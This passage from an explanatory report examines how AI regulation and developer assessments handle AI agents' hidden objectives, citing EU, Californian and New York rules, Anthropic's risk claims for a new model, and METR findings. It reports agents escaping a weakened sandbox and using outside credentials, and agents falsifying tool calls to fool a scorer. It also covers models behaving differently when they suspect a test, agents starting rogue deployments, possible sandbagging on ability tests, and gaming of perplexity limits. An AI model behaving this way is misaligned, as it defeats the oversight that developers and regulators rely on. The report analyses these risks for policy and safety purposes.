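| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Whether a high-risk system can log events, and whether companies keep the logs | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
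| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice | Tests of the most capable general-purpose models, including their tendencies | Since 2 August 2025, with full enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Whether a developer describes risks honestly, follows its own published framework and reports incidents | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | From 1 January 2027 |

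### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

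The Act specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the provider must work out which events to log.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the law firm Cooley reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Another law firm, VdA, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms the first date for systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses.

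Annex III covers recruitment, so an agent that screens job applicants will need logs. Six months of logs may be too little to reveal a bias that shows up only across hundreds of hiring decisions. Annex III does not cover buying laboratory equipment, so the purchasing company would not breach these articles if it kept no agent log.

The Act's definition of an AI system refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", and many of its duties depend on a system's "intended purpose". It defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, for example in its instructions and advertising. This purpose is close to an assigned objective, which anyone can read.

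Article 5's ban on harmful manipulation, which has applied since February 2025, comes closer to a rule about latent objectives. It covers manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Either is enough, so a regulator that can prove the effect doesn't have to establish the objective.

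### Tests and statements about risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show compliance, sets out what this involves. It distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensities, or tendencies. The propensities it lists include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, power-seeking and harmful resistance to having its goals modified.

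The code therefore asks developers to investigate much of what the loyalty rule covers. But to decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and they may also include propensities. A developer could test for power-seeking, report the results and still set its limit for acceptable risk based only on what the model can do. The postponement did not affect this part of the Act, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, kept its August 2026 date for full enforcement.

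SB 53 relies more on what developers say. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally will circumvent oversight. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer wrote that its model was unlikely to have dangerous goals, a court would ask whether that was reasonable given the evidence at the time, and would not have to decide whether the model had such goals.

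Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. The rule is about conduct, but motive could still be disputed. In the Hugging Face intrusion, for example, agents falsified tool calls to fool a scorer that did not exist. Lawyers could disagree about whether this was deception against OpenAI.

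New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

None of these laws requires a model to have a good latent objective. A developer would not be in breach solely because its model turned out to be score-seeking. The developer could be in breach if it had skipped a required test, ignored its framework, made claims about the risk that it had no good reason to believe, or failed to report an incident.

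Many of the tools regulators could use to check more are already in use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement while a model runs. Fifteen use technology that at least one major provider has in commercial production. The rating covers only whether the technology exists, not whether it would give a regulator enough assurance. Ansari finds no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside a model, although controls on the surrounding platform can survive.

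Of the twenty verification mechanisms, only chain-of-thought monitoring could reveal why an agent acted as well as what it did. A second rater independently scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five. They disagreed on chain-of-thought monitoring, which the second rater considered less ready than Ansari did.

### How Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.2

Developers still have to judge an agent's objectives, even if the law sets no standard for them. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved organisations and Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic judged the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations to be low.

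The November system card builds on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report rests its assessment on eight claims, and the card describes how the new model affects each one. The blogger thezvi summarises the changes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

| Claim in the August report | What it mainly concerns | Effect of Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Ability | Weakened, but Anthropic still accepts it |
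| 2. The misalignment Anthropic knows about should do little harm | Known tendencies | None |
| 3. Severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Objectives | Weakened |
| 4. Severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts should do little harm | Objectives | Weakened |
| 5 and 6. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, with less confidence if the misalignment is pervasive and unknown | Control of actions | None |
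| 7. Anthropic has considered the right threats | Completeness | None |
| 8. The risk that somebody has deliberately misaligned a model is low | People | None |

The third and fourth claims come closest to describing the model's latent objective. Anthropic accepts that the new model's abilities weaken part of the argument for both, but says it had more support for these conclusions than it needed.

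The August report supports the third claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an alignment assessment. As a simplified example, suppose the odds of severe hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, and each line of evidence makes them five times smaller. All four would bring the odds to 1 to 2,500. Without the alignment assessment, the odds would still be as low as 1 to 500.

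But this calculation assumes that the four lines of evidence are independent. If Anthropic believes its earlier models were safe partly because they passed similar assessments, a weakness in those assessments also weakens the argument from experience. The odds would then be 1 to 100. thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that describing each model by its differences from the last encourages a company to dismiss every small change and keep using the same argument for too long.

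### What the sandbox tests add

The clearest evidence about Mythos 5.2's actions comes from more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The awareness scores in the last column, reported by cheema, come from separate automated audits.

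| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Audits in which awareness of a test affected a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

For Mythos 5.2, 3.1% is about 56 scenarios, compared with roughly 700 for Mythos 5. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be due to chance. These figures measure actions, but they are also some evidence about objectives, because the scenarios distinguish a model that will finish a task by any means from one that will stop at a limit.

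Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and suspicion alone could explain why Mythos 5.2 used outside credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 never used them when it suspected a test, and otherwise used them as often as Mythos 5 did, it would have had to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute found a rate of 96% in a different test, so such a high rate is possible.

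The audit scores make this explanation less likely. If awareness had prevented the behaviour in 43% of scenarios, the rate would have fallen only to about 22%. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also have nearly the same awareness score, yet Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files about six times as often. The comparison is rough because the audits and the sandbox tests use different scenarios, but it suggests much of the improvement has another cause. It could be a change in what the model pursues, or a narrower habit of leaving other people's credentials alone.

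Anthropic says that the model's suspicion of being tested makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The company therefore also uses monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, outside testing and interpretability research. The internal transcripts are especially useful because they record actions in real work, where fewer things look like a test. Interpretability bears more directly on objectives, but Anthropic's published awareness score of 43% counts only audits rated 6 or more out of 10. It excludes audits in which the model may have recognised a test without acting on this, so readers can't tell how often it recognised a test overall.

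The rating has changed once this year, in response to recorded actions. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic explained that it had changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. To look for more, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents but no others of similar or worse severity. A company that discovers one bad objective has no comparable archive to search for others.

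The evidence supports a low rating for this release, but much of it concerns what the model can do and what safeguards would catch. Anthropic has not established what the model's latent objective is, and its argument does not depend on knowing it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR examined whole companies instead of individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The evidence included tests of unreleased models and information about how the companies' staff used them. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically.

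METR sorted its evidence into three categories: means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them), and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the company's safeguards). Because METR defines motive in terms of attempts, an investigator can study it without determining an agent's ultimate objectives.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) focuses mainly on the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. But starting one is much easier than keeping it going. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes the models as comically bad at key parts of the process, which limited the damage they could do.

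Evidence about agents' abilities can therefore make up for uncertainty about their motives. Suppose agents that tried to keep a rogue deployment going would be capable of it in 2% of cases, and safeguards would fail to stop 30% of capable attempts. Even if every agent tried, the chance of success would be 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.6%. Proving that only one agent in ten would try would lower this to 0.06%, a reduction of about half a percentage point.

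If the agents' ability rose to 60% and the safeguards stayed the same, assuming the worst about motive would give a risk of 18%. Proving that only one agent in ten would try would then reduce that figure by about 16 percentage points. An auditor can ignore motive without greatly overstating the risk only while agents are incapable or well contained. The advocacy newsletter secureainow, in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, quotes METR's warning that means, motive and opportunity "could all significantly increase" within months.

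The headings are also less independent than multiplying them implies. An agent with a bad motive might deliberately do badly on ability tests, which would make its means look weak. The first of Anthropic's eight claims, about covert capabilities, has the same problem.

Outsiders have to take some of the public report on trust, because METR wrote a separate private report for each company and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. But METR had access that a customer or a court would not normally have, and it assessed several companies in the same way.

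### Limiting what can be measured

If limiting a model's ability can compensate for not knowing its objectives, regulators could limit ability directly. Some rules already use the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of ability. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can estimate that figure, and a regulator can check it against computing records.

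Ansari points out that the EU threshold ignores the computing power a model uses after training. In one illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is under the threshold, matches one trained with 10²⁶ by making repeated attempts or reasoning for longer.

Anthropic's own policy has a threshold closer to what matters. It is met when AI doubles the pace of the company's AI research. thezvi reports that METR estimated the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That estimate was for an internal model newer than Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had confidently placed below the threshold. thezvi argues that the two models are too similar to justify that confidence. The day after the release, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build next.

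Help Net Security also reports that Anthropic limited Mythos 5.2's gains in some skills that could speed up AI research. thezvi finds it plausible that the company did this to stay below the threshold. If so, the threshold partly worked, because it led a developer to hold back a dangerous ability. It also gave the company a reason to target the measured skills in particular.

A regulator could instead limit a more general measure of ability, such as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three words that actually come next, the product of those probabilities is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would stop a company from going below a set level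 until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

This calculation is useful for enforcement because anyone with the model's probabilities and an agreed set of texts can repeat it, and two auditors should get the same answer. They don't need to interpret the model's reasoning or decide whether it classified its situation as a test.

But developers can easily game perplexity, for example by making the model's predictions look less certain. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.8 each time, for a perplexity of 1.25. If the developer flattens the probabilities so that the correct word gets 0.5, the perplexity rises to 2. An agent that always picks the most likely word would still write the same text and take the same actions. An auditor could catch this particular trick by testing for it, but would then be checking whether the measurement is honest as well as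 reading the number.

The limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became more inclined to follow its grader as such training went on, so more of it could make a model's objectives worse while its perplexity stayed within the limit. However, Pachocki and colleagues found that models that predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, so a limit on perplexity might help keep an agent's chain of thought informative.

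The purchasing company's agent would have the same perplexity on a given text whether its maker called it loyal or score-seeking. A limit could reduce the harm a disloyal agent could do, but the company could not use it to determine which kind of agent it had.
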